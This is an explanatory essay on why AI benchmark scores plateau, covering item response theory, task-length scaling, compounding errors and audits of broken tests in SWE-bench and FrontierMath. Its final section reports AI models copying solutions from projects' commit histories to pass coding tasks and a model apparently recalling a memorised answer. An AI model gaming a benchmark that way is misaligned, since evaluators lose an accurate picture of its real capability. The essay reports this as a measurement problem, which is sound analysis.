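# Why AI scores on narrow benchmarks level off, and what that says about general capability

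## Narrow tests, general capability and the inference from one to the other

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most common kind is a set of exam questions scored as a percentage, but researchers also use ratings from chess games and accuracy scores for predicted protein structures. Scores tend to rise for some years and then flatten. The cause may lie in the test, the task, the method developers were using, or the systems themselves. Whether the flattening is a sign that AI as a whole is slowing down, as people often assume, depends on which of these caused it.

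One recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from open-source Python projects. The system receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it was before a human programmer addressed the problem. It writes a change and passes if the changed code satisfies tests that the system never sees. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose quickly at first, then slowed, going from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI, which had assembled the set, asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset.

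The curve alone can't show whether the best system still has room to improve, because it would look the same either way. The best system fails about 19 in every 100 of the 500 problems. If all the problems are fair, it can still improve a lot. But if the problems it fails have faulty tests that reject every correct solution, its score can't go any higher.

### Plateau, ceiling, saturation, stagnation

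A plateau is a period when the best score hardly rises, whatever the cause. The ceiling of a test is the highest score attainable in practice, often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong or the scoring is noisy. Saturation is a plateau near the ceiling, where the top systems can no longer be distinguished by their scores. Stagnation is a plateau well below the ceiling, which a better method may still end.

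The distinction here between saturation and stagnation follows *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is saturated when the leading scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the ceiling. If the scores are close together but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The paper also turns its definition of saturation into a numerical index. The definition describes a leaderboard at one moment, whereas a plateau happens over months. Leading scores can therefore be close together without a plateau, as when five laboratories are level with one another but all improving.

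Hardly anyone knows a benchmark's ceiling in advance, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score to date as a stand-in. They concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart. Human performance is no substitute for the ceiling, because a test is still useful when two systems both beat people at it but differ measurably from each other.

If a test is valid, saturation means that systems have mastered the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give the example of MNIST in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits that researchers used for some years to test new techniques. Current methods label about 99.87% of the test images correctly, and researchers regard the problem as solved. The flat curve on MNIST therefore gives little reason to conclude that AI has stalled.

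### Depth in one task, breadth over many

Benchmarks were deliberately narrow from the start. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to the failure of more ambitious projects. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of AI research, gave a group of students a single summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. Researchers kept failing to deliver on such ambitious promises, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, struggled to judge whether the field was advancing. In the late 1980s it adopted an approach later called the Common Task Framework, which combined one concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and scoring on data that the competitors had not seen. This made progress measurable, but it meant that nobody could claim to be measuring intelligence.

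Researchers went back to making larger claims anyway. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects that researchers came to treat ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language exercises, as milestones towards general vision or general language understanding.

A narrow capability is skill at one clearly bounded task or a small set of them, while a general capability is skill across a wide range of tasks, including learning new ones. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats performance and generality as separate axes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with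 people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
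| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The right-hand column is too dated to be a guide to the systems of 2026. The bottom row is more useful. Stockfish is a chess engine that can beat any living player but cannot draft a letter. AlphaZero plays chess and other board games, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. All three are at the top of the scale for depth and at the low end for breadth.

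Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, they rated the leading chatbots "Emerging" overall because the chatbots wrote short essays at the Competent level but handled mathematics and most other tasks at the Emerging level. Suppose a system must reach a given level on 90 of 100 tasks to be rated at that level. (Morris and colleagues don't fix the share, but they expect it to be very high and short of 100%.) If the system is at Level 3 on 60 tasks, including chess, and at Level 1 on the other 40, its overall rating is Level 1. Improving its chess to Level 5 would not change that rating. If its chess leveled off at Level 3, the overall rating could still rise to Level 2 once 30 of the 40 weak tasks reached that level. But if 11 of the weak tasks never got past Level 1, the overall rating would stay at Level 1 regardless of progress elsewhere,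 because at most 89 tasks could reach Level 2.

A score that levels off at a superhuman level has little bearing on general capability, but flat scores on a dozen tasks that most adults do easily could be strong evidence about it.

A grid with only two columns, narrow and general, is a crude measure of breadth, and later work has tried to refine it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, records a complaint from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid has nothing between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) combines breadth and depth into one score from 0 to 100%, where 100% represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

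In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose profiling a system's abilities instead of giving it a single label. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and would place the system on the human distribution for each one. They expect the profile to be uneven, and they expect that a system with a serious weakness in one faculty would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

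None of this supplies the missing list of tasks. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark for their grid. They think it is impossible to list everything a general intelligence could do, so they call for a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. General capability therefore has several workable definitions but no agreed measurement, which is why people use narrow scores as evidence for it.

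### From a flat score to a general slowdown

The pessimistic argument is short: this score has stopped rising, so AI has stopped improving. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a useful way to take such arguments apart. They write every conclusion from a benchmark as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the conclusion, and $A$ for the assumptions that one must add to get there. In the pessimistic argument, $A$ contains three premises:

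1. The score tracks skill at the task, so that growing skill would show up as a rising score.
2. The skill has stopped growing; it has not merely paused, or gone unmeasured.
3. The skill tracks general capability, so that systems which were becoming more capable overall would also be getting better at this task.

That a score tracks skill sounds trivial, but it takes some work even in the simplest setting. For a system $f$ and a test with $n$ questions $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the measured error is

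$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average error over all questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that suffice for the measured error to approximate it: the system has not learned from the test questions, the questions are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

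Each condition can fail. If the questions leaked into the training data, systems may reach the top of the scale early, and their scores can't reflect later gains in real skill. If there are few questions, random variation hides small improvements. Even when a test meets all three conditions, scores can level off while skill keeps growing, because the scale has a maximum. A system that answers 99% of the questions correctly can gain at most one more percentage point, however much it improves.

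The claim that the skill has stopped growing can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Progress may have paused because one method is exhausted and the next has not yet arrived. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a stagnant test can start to separate systems again after a change of approach, such as a move to models that are built around step-by-step reasoning or equipped with tools. Scores can also look flat because new results are missing. Many leaderboards omit new models, and OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified altogether.

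Sometimes scores level off because the task allows nothing better. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are predictable at all. If they are not, the plateau reflects the unpredictability of human lives and reveals little about the models. But the same result could also come from too small a sample or from information that nobody had collected, and researchers would have to rule out both before concluding that the outcomes are unpredictable.

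Of the three premises, the link from one skill to general capability is the most open to challenge. It raises a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what people use it to measure. Raji and colleagues take their title from a children's book about a museum of everything in the whole wide world. The museum holds arbitrary collections, such as the Carrot Room, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They see the same fault in benchmarks that claim generality. The tasks are finite and specific, and the designers often chose whatever was easy to obtain, without a theory of the ability they were testing.

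Chess is the standard example of why skill at a narrow task doesn't imply general capability. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, recounts that people once assumed a machine would need to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people, who also had general intelligence. Programmers then built decent chess programs that had no general intelligence and only searched through possible moves.

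Inferring general capability from a narrow test may be more reliable for systems that do many things. If language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others (statisticians would speak of a general factor), a flat score on one of those tests is at least some evidence about the rest. Even then, a flat score on a skill the system has already mastered is weak evidence, because a system can keep improving at law after it has stopped improving at spelling.

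### The rival claim

Optimists can grant nearly all of this. Narrow scores end, they say, but general methods keep finding new domains, and so overall progress goes on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains the materials for such a case. It lists tasks in which machines have surpassed people, from chess through Go and shogi to protein structure, and then describes a clear trend from systems built for one task towards general-purpose ones. There is a commercial reason to expect more of the same, since customers pay for useful systems and a developer who has exhausted one task has every incentive to try another. The argument still needs two assumptions of its own:

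1. Skill or method carries over, so that whatever produced the gains in one domain will produce gains in the next.
2. Improvable domains remain, in which systems are well short of the ceiling and in which improvement would count as general capability.

Skill carries over when a single trained system gets better at tasks nobody trained it for, while method carries over when developers can apply the same recipe to a new field and train again. The second is the weaker claim, since people still have to prepare each new domain. If the method doesn't carry over either, every advance is a separate engineering project, and a long list of successes reflects heavy spending more than general ability. Relatedly, Morris and colleagues emphasise learning new skills because no developer can optimise a system in advance for every use people will make of it.

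It is easy to find tasks that machines still do badly, but harder to find ones where improvement is both possible and valuable. Some may resemble the Fragile Families Challenge, where no better answer was available. Others are improvable but trivial. Raji and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who remarked that many of her colleagues had sought the best classifier for irises or mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology. A field could keep adding trivial domains like these forever, and its rising scores would together mean very little.

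*The AI Progress Paradox* observes that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve parts of them, and uses this as a reason to expect that human-level AI will take a long time. But these discoveries also provide a steady supply of new domains, which optimists need for their argument. Which side this favours depends on how fast systems master the new tasks compared with how fast the tasks appear.

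Inferring general progress from a rising chess rating and inferring a general slowdown from a flat one both assume that skill at chess tracks general capability. Anyone who rejects that assumption to dismiss the plateau must also stop citing the rise as evidence of general progress. Likewise, a pessimist who dismissed the victories of chess engines on those grounds cannot later cite their plateau as evidence of a general slowdown.

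Results from many similar benchmarks are weaker evidence about general capability than their number suggests. *The AI Progress Paradox* offers the comparison of a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments but does not become a contender for the Tour de France as a result. Rising scores on twenty similar tasks may amount to a single achievement, and twenty similar tests that have saturated may also count as only one.

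The inference from a narrow skill to general capability is limited in the same way whether the skill is growing or has levelled off. The scores themselves err in different ways. Leaked questions and training aimed at one test make a rise look larger than the growth in skill behind it, while a low ceiling can produce a plateau even though the skill is still growing. How general a system is and whether it is becoming more general are also separate questions. Morris and colleagues note that to show a system falls short of a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A persistent low score on an ordinary human task is therefore good evidence of a gap today, but much weaker evidence that the system's other abilities have stopped growing.

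## Why a score flattens while ability keeps rising

A percentage score can't exceed 100, and that limit alone can flatten a curve of scores while skill keeps growing. People who design exams for humans have long faced this problem. They usually use item response theory, which treats a score as the result of an ability that nobody can observe directly.

### The item-response curve

In a common version of the theory, the chance $p$ that a system solves a task is

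$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's latent ability, which has to be inferred from its results, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The task's difficulty, $b$, is on the same scale as $\theta$, and a system whose ability equals $b$ solves the task half the time. The slope $a$ controls how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes $b$. If $a$ is large, systems just below the difficulty nearly always fail and systems just above it nearly always succeed, whereas if $a$ is small, the chance rises gradually over a wide range of ability.

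Suppose a test has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the best system's ability rises by one unit a year, from −3 to 4.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | | 0.05 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 0.14 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 | 3 |
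| 8 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 55 | 4 |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but the scores alone suggest a slow start, a breakthrough around years 4 and 5, and then fading progress. The yearly gains in score grow and then shrink because the score rises at a rate of $a\,p(1-p)$ per unit of ability, which is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. At 98%, a small improvement in ability adds about a thirteenth of what it would add at 50%.

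The last two columns of the table undo the bend. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b),$$

so a steady rise in ability produces a straight line in log-odds. The move from 95% to 98% is as large on this scale as the move from 50% to 73%. In both cases the odds multiply by about 2.7.

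Converting a flattening score to log-odds is a sensible first check, but near the top of the scale a single question can change the log-odds a lot. On a 100-question test, going from 98 to 99 correct answers raises them by 0.7, which is most of a year's progress in the example. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. If the test's ceiling is below 100%, the log-odds will level off too.

### How the mix of difficulties shapes the curve

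Real tests contain easy and hard tasks, and the overall score is the average of many such curves. Which tasks the designer happened to include can change the picture completely. Suppose that every task is fairly sharp, with a slope of 3, and that ability again rises one unit a year. Three tests built from such tasks would give these scores:

| Ability | All tasks at difficulty 0 | Difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4 | Half the tasks at −3, half at 3 |
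|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0% | 13% | 25% |
| −2 | 0% | 25% | 48% |
| −1 | 5% | 38% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 52% |
| 3 | 100% | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 98% |

Tasks in the first test span a narrow range of difficulty, so nearly all the visible progress happens within two years. The second test has a wide range, and the same progress appears as an almost straight line of about 12 points a year. On the third test, the score stays at about 50% for years while the system keeps improving, because there are no tasks of medium difficulty for it to start solving. That plateau is far below the maximum score and would look like stagnation.

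Analysts can summarise a whole benchmark with a single curve of score against ability, as the research institute Epoch AI does when it fits many benchmarks to one scale. The curve is steep if the benchmark's questions span a narrow range of difficulty and shallow if they span a wide one.

Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an online forum essay, that the typical benchmark is a mixed set of tasks, which its designers may have clustered around one level of difficulty. A ten-point gain early in a benchmark's life can therefore represent quite different progress from the same gain later.

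### Steady on which scale?

In the examples so far, ability was assumed to rise "one unit a year", but nobody can check that a unit is the same amount of ability at −3 as at 3.

To see how much freedom this leaves, define a new ability $\varphi = e^{\theta}$ and a new difficulty $\beta = e^{b}$. With a slope of 1, the item-response formula becomes

$$p = \frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\beta},$$

which predicts exactly the same scores. Yet in the eight-year example $\varphi$ goes from 0.05 to 55, growing by a factor of 2.7 every year. Plotted as $\theta$, progress is steady. Plotted as $\varphi$, it is exponential. No test result could favour one plot over the other, because both descriptions fit every result equally well.

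In the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. On an item-response curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Those sizes depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and other shapes may fit just as well. Lewis cites an Epoch AI comparison in which the usual S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained about the same share of the variation in benchmark scores (0.864 and 0.868).

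The choice strongly affects how to interpret a plateau. On the straight line, the 7 points gained in year 7 of the example would represent less than a third of the ability gained in year 5, and the flattening would be a real slowdown. So the item-response curve shows that a flattening score is compatible with steady progress, but it can't establish that progress was steady.

Enough data can sometimes show which curve shape fits best. Lewis mentions that chess ratings once assumed a normal distribution of performance, until it became clear that weaker players win more often than that assumption predicts. But the candidate curves differ most at very low and very high scores, where AI benchmark results are noisy.

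Better data would not settle the question of construct validity either. Lewis notes that even a perfect scale for the tendency to answer maths questions correctly would not be a scale of mathematical ability.

Changing the scale used to measure ability doesn't change how systems rank, as long as higher abilities stay above lower ones. We therefore need units to judge whether progress has halved, but not to judge whether this year's best system is better at these tasks than last year's. Even the ranking can depend on the mix of tasks, though. Lizka points to FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, where some models solved fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the hardest ones. Which of two such models scores higher depends on how many problems of each kind the designers wrote.

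The other way out is to tie ability to a quantity from outside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and uses the time as the measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon $h$ is the length of task it completes half the time. For a task that takes people a time $t$, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{a}},$$

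which is the item-response formula again, with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. The difference is that the difficulties come from a stopwatch and not from the models' own results. A horizon of two hours is twice a horizon of one hour, and the scale has a genuine zero. Lizka counts time horizons among the more natural units for this reason.

Lewis agrees that the unit is real but doubts that it measures capability in equal steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. In the same results, the share of METR's tasks that models complete rose roughly in straight lines while the horizon grew exponentially, gaining about six percentage points each time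 the horizon doubled.

Human completion times also depend on who is timed. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers on maintenance tasks from METR's codebase. Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an analysis by Jonas Moss in which accounting for such differences changed the horizon at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

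None of this undermines the statement that a model completes half of a particular set of twelve-hour tasks. A reader can judge how useful such a model is without deciding what units to measure ability in.

### Small gains near the top

How much the last few percentage points matter depends on the use. For an autopilot, Lewis suggests, almost all the value may lie in the final fraction of a percent, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate. Long tasks are closer to the autopilot. If a task consists of $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this to one half and solving for $n$ gives the number of steps that the system completes half the time:

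$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, $n$ is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. When $p$ is close to 1, the formula is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to $n$, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

If each test question in the eight-year example counts as one step, the formula gives a task length of about 2 steps in year 5, 5 in year 6, 14 in year 7 and 38 in year 8. The score rose only 3 points in the final year, its smallest gain, but task length still grew by a factor of more than 2.5.

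The same improvement therefore produces different gains on tests of short and long tasks. If accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, the score on a test of single steps rises by 4 points, while the score on a test of twenty-step tasks rises from 36% to 82%. Lewis thinks something like this may have distorted METR's results. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the others are longer pieces of work. Scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, some of the apparent acceleration of 2024 could come from this change in task type. Lewis considers this explanation plausible but has not ruled out that the acceleration was real.

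In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They calculate the accuracy per step a system would need for the length of task it can complete to keep doubling. The required accuracy is 50% for a single step, then rises to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99% with successive doublings. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

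The researchers call the formula illustrative because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects itself. To see how real models behave, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

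All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models made few errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping track of a total. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although a test of the first turn alone would have shown hardly any difference between most of them.

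In another experiment, the researchers let models write out their reasoning and measured the most words they could total in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All three were leading models in 2025 but no longer are. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. The models would tie on an ordinary exam of a few hundred questions, even though GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

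### When errors are not independent

In the experiments with the running total, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing length of the conversation might make the task harder whatever the text contained, or the models might be reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

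Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. The model's own errors made further errors more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free but still got worse when it contained errors.

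Telling models to check their earlier totals did not stop self-conditioning. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier ones. The clearest exception was a set of Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore a weakness of certain models and ways of running them, and most leading systems now reason before they answer.

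The finding breaks the formula's independence assumption, but Sinha and colleagues count a task as completed only if no turn contains an error. Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, when the task has already failed, so it doesn't change the completion rate. The decline in accuracy that limits how long a task the model can complete comes from length instead. Self-conditioning matters more in work where an early mistake can still be corrected, because it makes recovery less likely.

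Whether systems recover from mistakes seems to depend on their environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that AI agents that write software often fail to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because error messages and similar feedback catch what their reasoning missed. It also reports that agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes but stay stuck because they lack such feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which deals with small models, cites evidence that a second attempt goes wrong more often if the failed attempt is still in the model's context. The formula's assumption that one error is fatal may therefore be too pessimistic for software work.

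Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is very different from real work, and that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for success at real work. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it is often a matter of opinion which step in such a task was wrong.

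In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested the formula $p^n$ on 10,664 runs with nine older or smaller models. It fitted best of the three curves he compared in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Both results can hold because the later average includes runs that had already gone wrong, while $p^n$ depends only on when the first error occurs. In other cases the formula failed badly. One model followed a hidden chain of links successfully in 87% of runs at eight steps. With a constant error rate, doubling the length squares the probability of success, which would give 76% at sixteen steps, but the model succeeded in only 13% of runs.

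METR's tasks have no agreed number of steps, so the question becomes whether the risk of failure stays constant per minute of human working time. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that it does, which would give each model a half-life like that of a radioactive element. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which every model's risk of failure appeared to fall as a task progressed.

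Mixing easy and hard tasks is a simpler way to get such a curve. Suppose a model has a constant accuracy of 99.9% per step on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It then completes 48% of fifty-step tasks and 45% of hundred-step tasks. If a model had the same error rate on every task and completed 48% of fifty-step tasks, it would complete only 23% of hundred-step tasks. The mixed result occurs because the model almost never gets through fifty steps of a hard task, so nearly all of its successes at either length are on easy ones. The risk of error per step seems to decline as tasks get longer, even though it never changes within any task. The average accuracy is also a poor guide to how long a task the model can complete. The formula gives a 50% success rate at about 13 steps for the average accuracy of just under 95%, but the model completes tasks of about 33 steps half the time.

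Zhao proves that these curves can't distinguish a falling risk from such a mixture. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never the others. Zhao separates these cases by looking at repeated attempts at the same task, and finds no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls within tasks. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest a rising risk, on assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer release, that result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks whose length was measured by timing people.

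The disagreement has little effect on estimates at 50% success, where most of the measurements are, but a large effect at high reliability. Even if accuracy is constant, a system that gets 99.9% of its steps right can complete 693-step tasks half the time, but only tasks of about 10 steps if it has to succeed 99% of the time. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's results about equally well and finds that the task length at 99% reliability is 20 times shorter on one than on the other.

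## What sets the ceiling of a test, and when it stops separating models

An item-response curve levels off at 100%, but a real test usually levels off sooner because some of its answer keys are wrong. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. If a share $q$ of the keys are wrong, a system that answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly scores roughly $p(1-q)$. It can gain a few extra points when its wrong answers match wrong keys.

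A few wrong answers in a test's key cause only a small share of a weak system's failures, but most of a strong system's. Suppose again that 5% of the key is wrong. A system that knows half the answers fails 52.5% of the questions, and only about a twentieth of those failures are correct answers marked wrong. For a system that knows 90% of the answers, the share is about a third, and for one that knows 99%, it is more than four fifths. Anyone who examines only the questions that the best systems fail will therefore find many errors in the key, even if the test has few overall.

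Programming benchmarks can also err in the other direction. Instead of an answer key they have automated tests, which may be so strict that they reject correct solutions or so lax that they accept wrong ones. If a share $r$ of the tasks reject everything and a share $l$ accept everything, the score is

$$p(1-r-l)+l.$$

A perfect programmer scores $1-r$ and a useless one scores $l$. Strict tests lower the ceiling, while lax tests raise the floor.

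### Three audits

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that weren't needed to fix the bug. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that doesn't use that name crashes. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description mentions a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

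The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, which puts the ceiling near 84%, about three points above the best score of 80.9%. The ceiling is approximate because OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If it did, the ceiling would be about 41%, well below the best score. o3 also consistently solved the other 362 problems, so their tests evidently accept at least some correct solutions.

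OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run each task's code examined the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter let through, so the true share could be higher.

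FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, had even more errors. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What reviewers examined closely | Judged faulty | Share of all tasks |
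|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | all four tiers, with AI help | 147 | 42% |

If every error in FrontierMath had made the correct answer count as wrong, the ceiling of the old version would have been 58%. If only the "fatal" errors did, which affected about a third of the problems, it would have been about 67%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. That is plausible, since wrong answer keys lower every score by roughly the same proportion.

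Faults like these are easier to find once systems are good. A wrong answer key goes unnoticed while nobody can solve the problem, but a strong system's answer gives reviewers something to compare the key with. All three audits also relied on AI models, either to pick out suspicious tasks or to check them.

### Scores above the ceiling

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, passing the 70% ceiling one might expect if 30% of the benchmark is broken.

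Lax tests explain part of the excess, because a system can pass them without a complete solution. The human reviewers gave lax tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Apart from these, about 25% of the tasks have faults that should make a correct solution fail, so the ceiling would be about 75%, or about 77% by the agents' figures. The best score is still several points above both estimates.

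The innocent explanation for the rest is that a capable model can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires by studying the surrounding code, in which case the task was unfair but not impossible. The other explanation is that the model already had the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

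A total above the supposed ceiling is therefore a reason to investigate, but success on specific tasks that should be impossible is stronger evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the total gain over the preceding six months.

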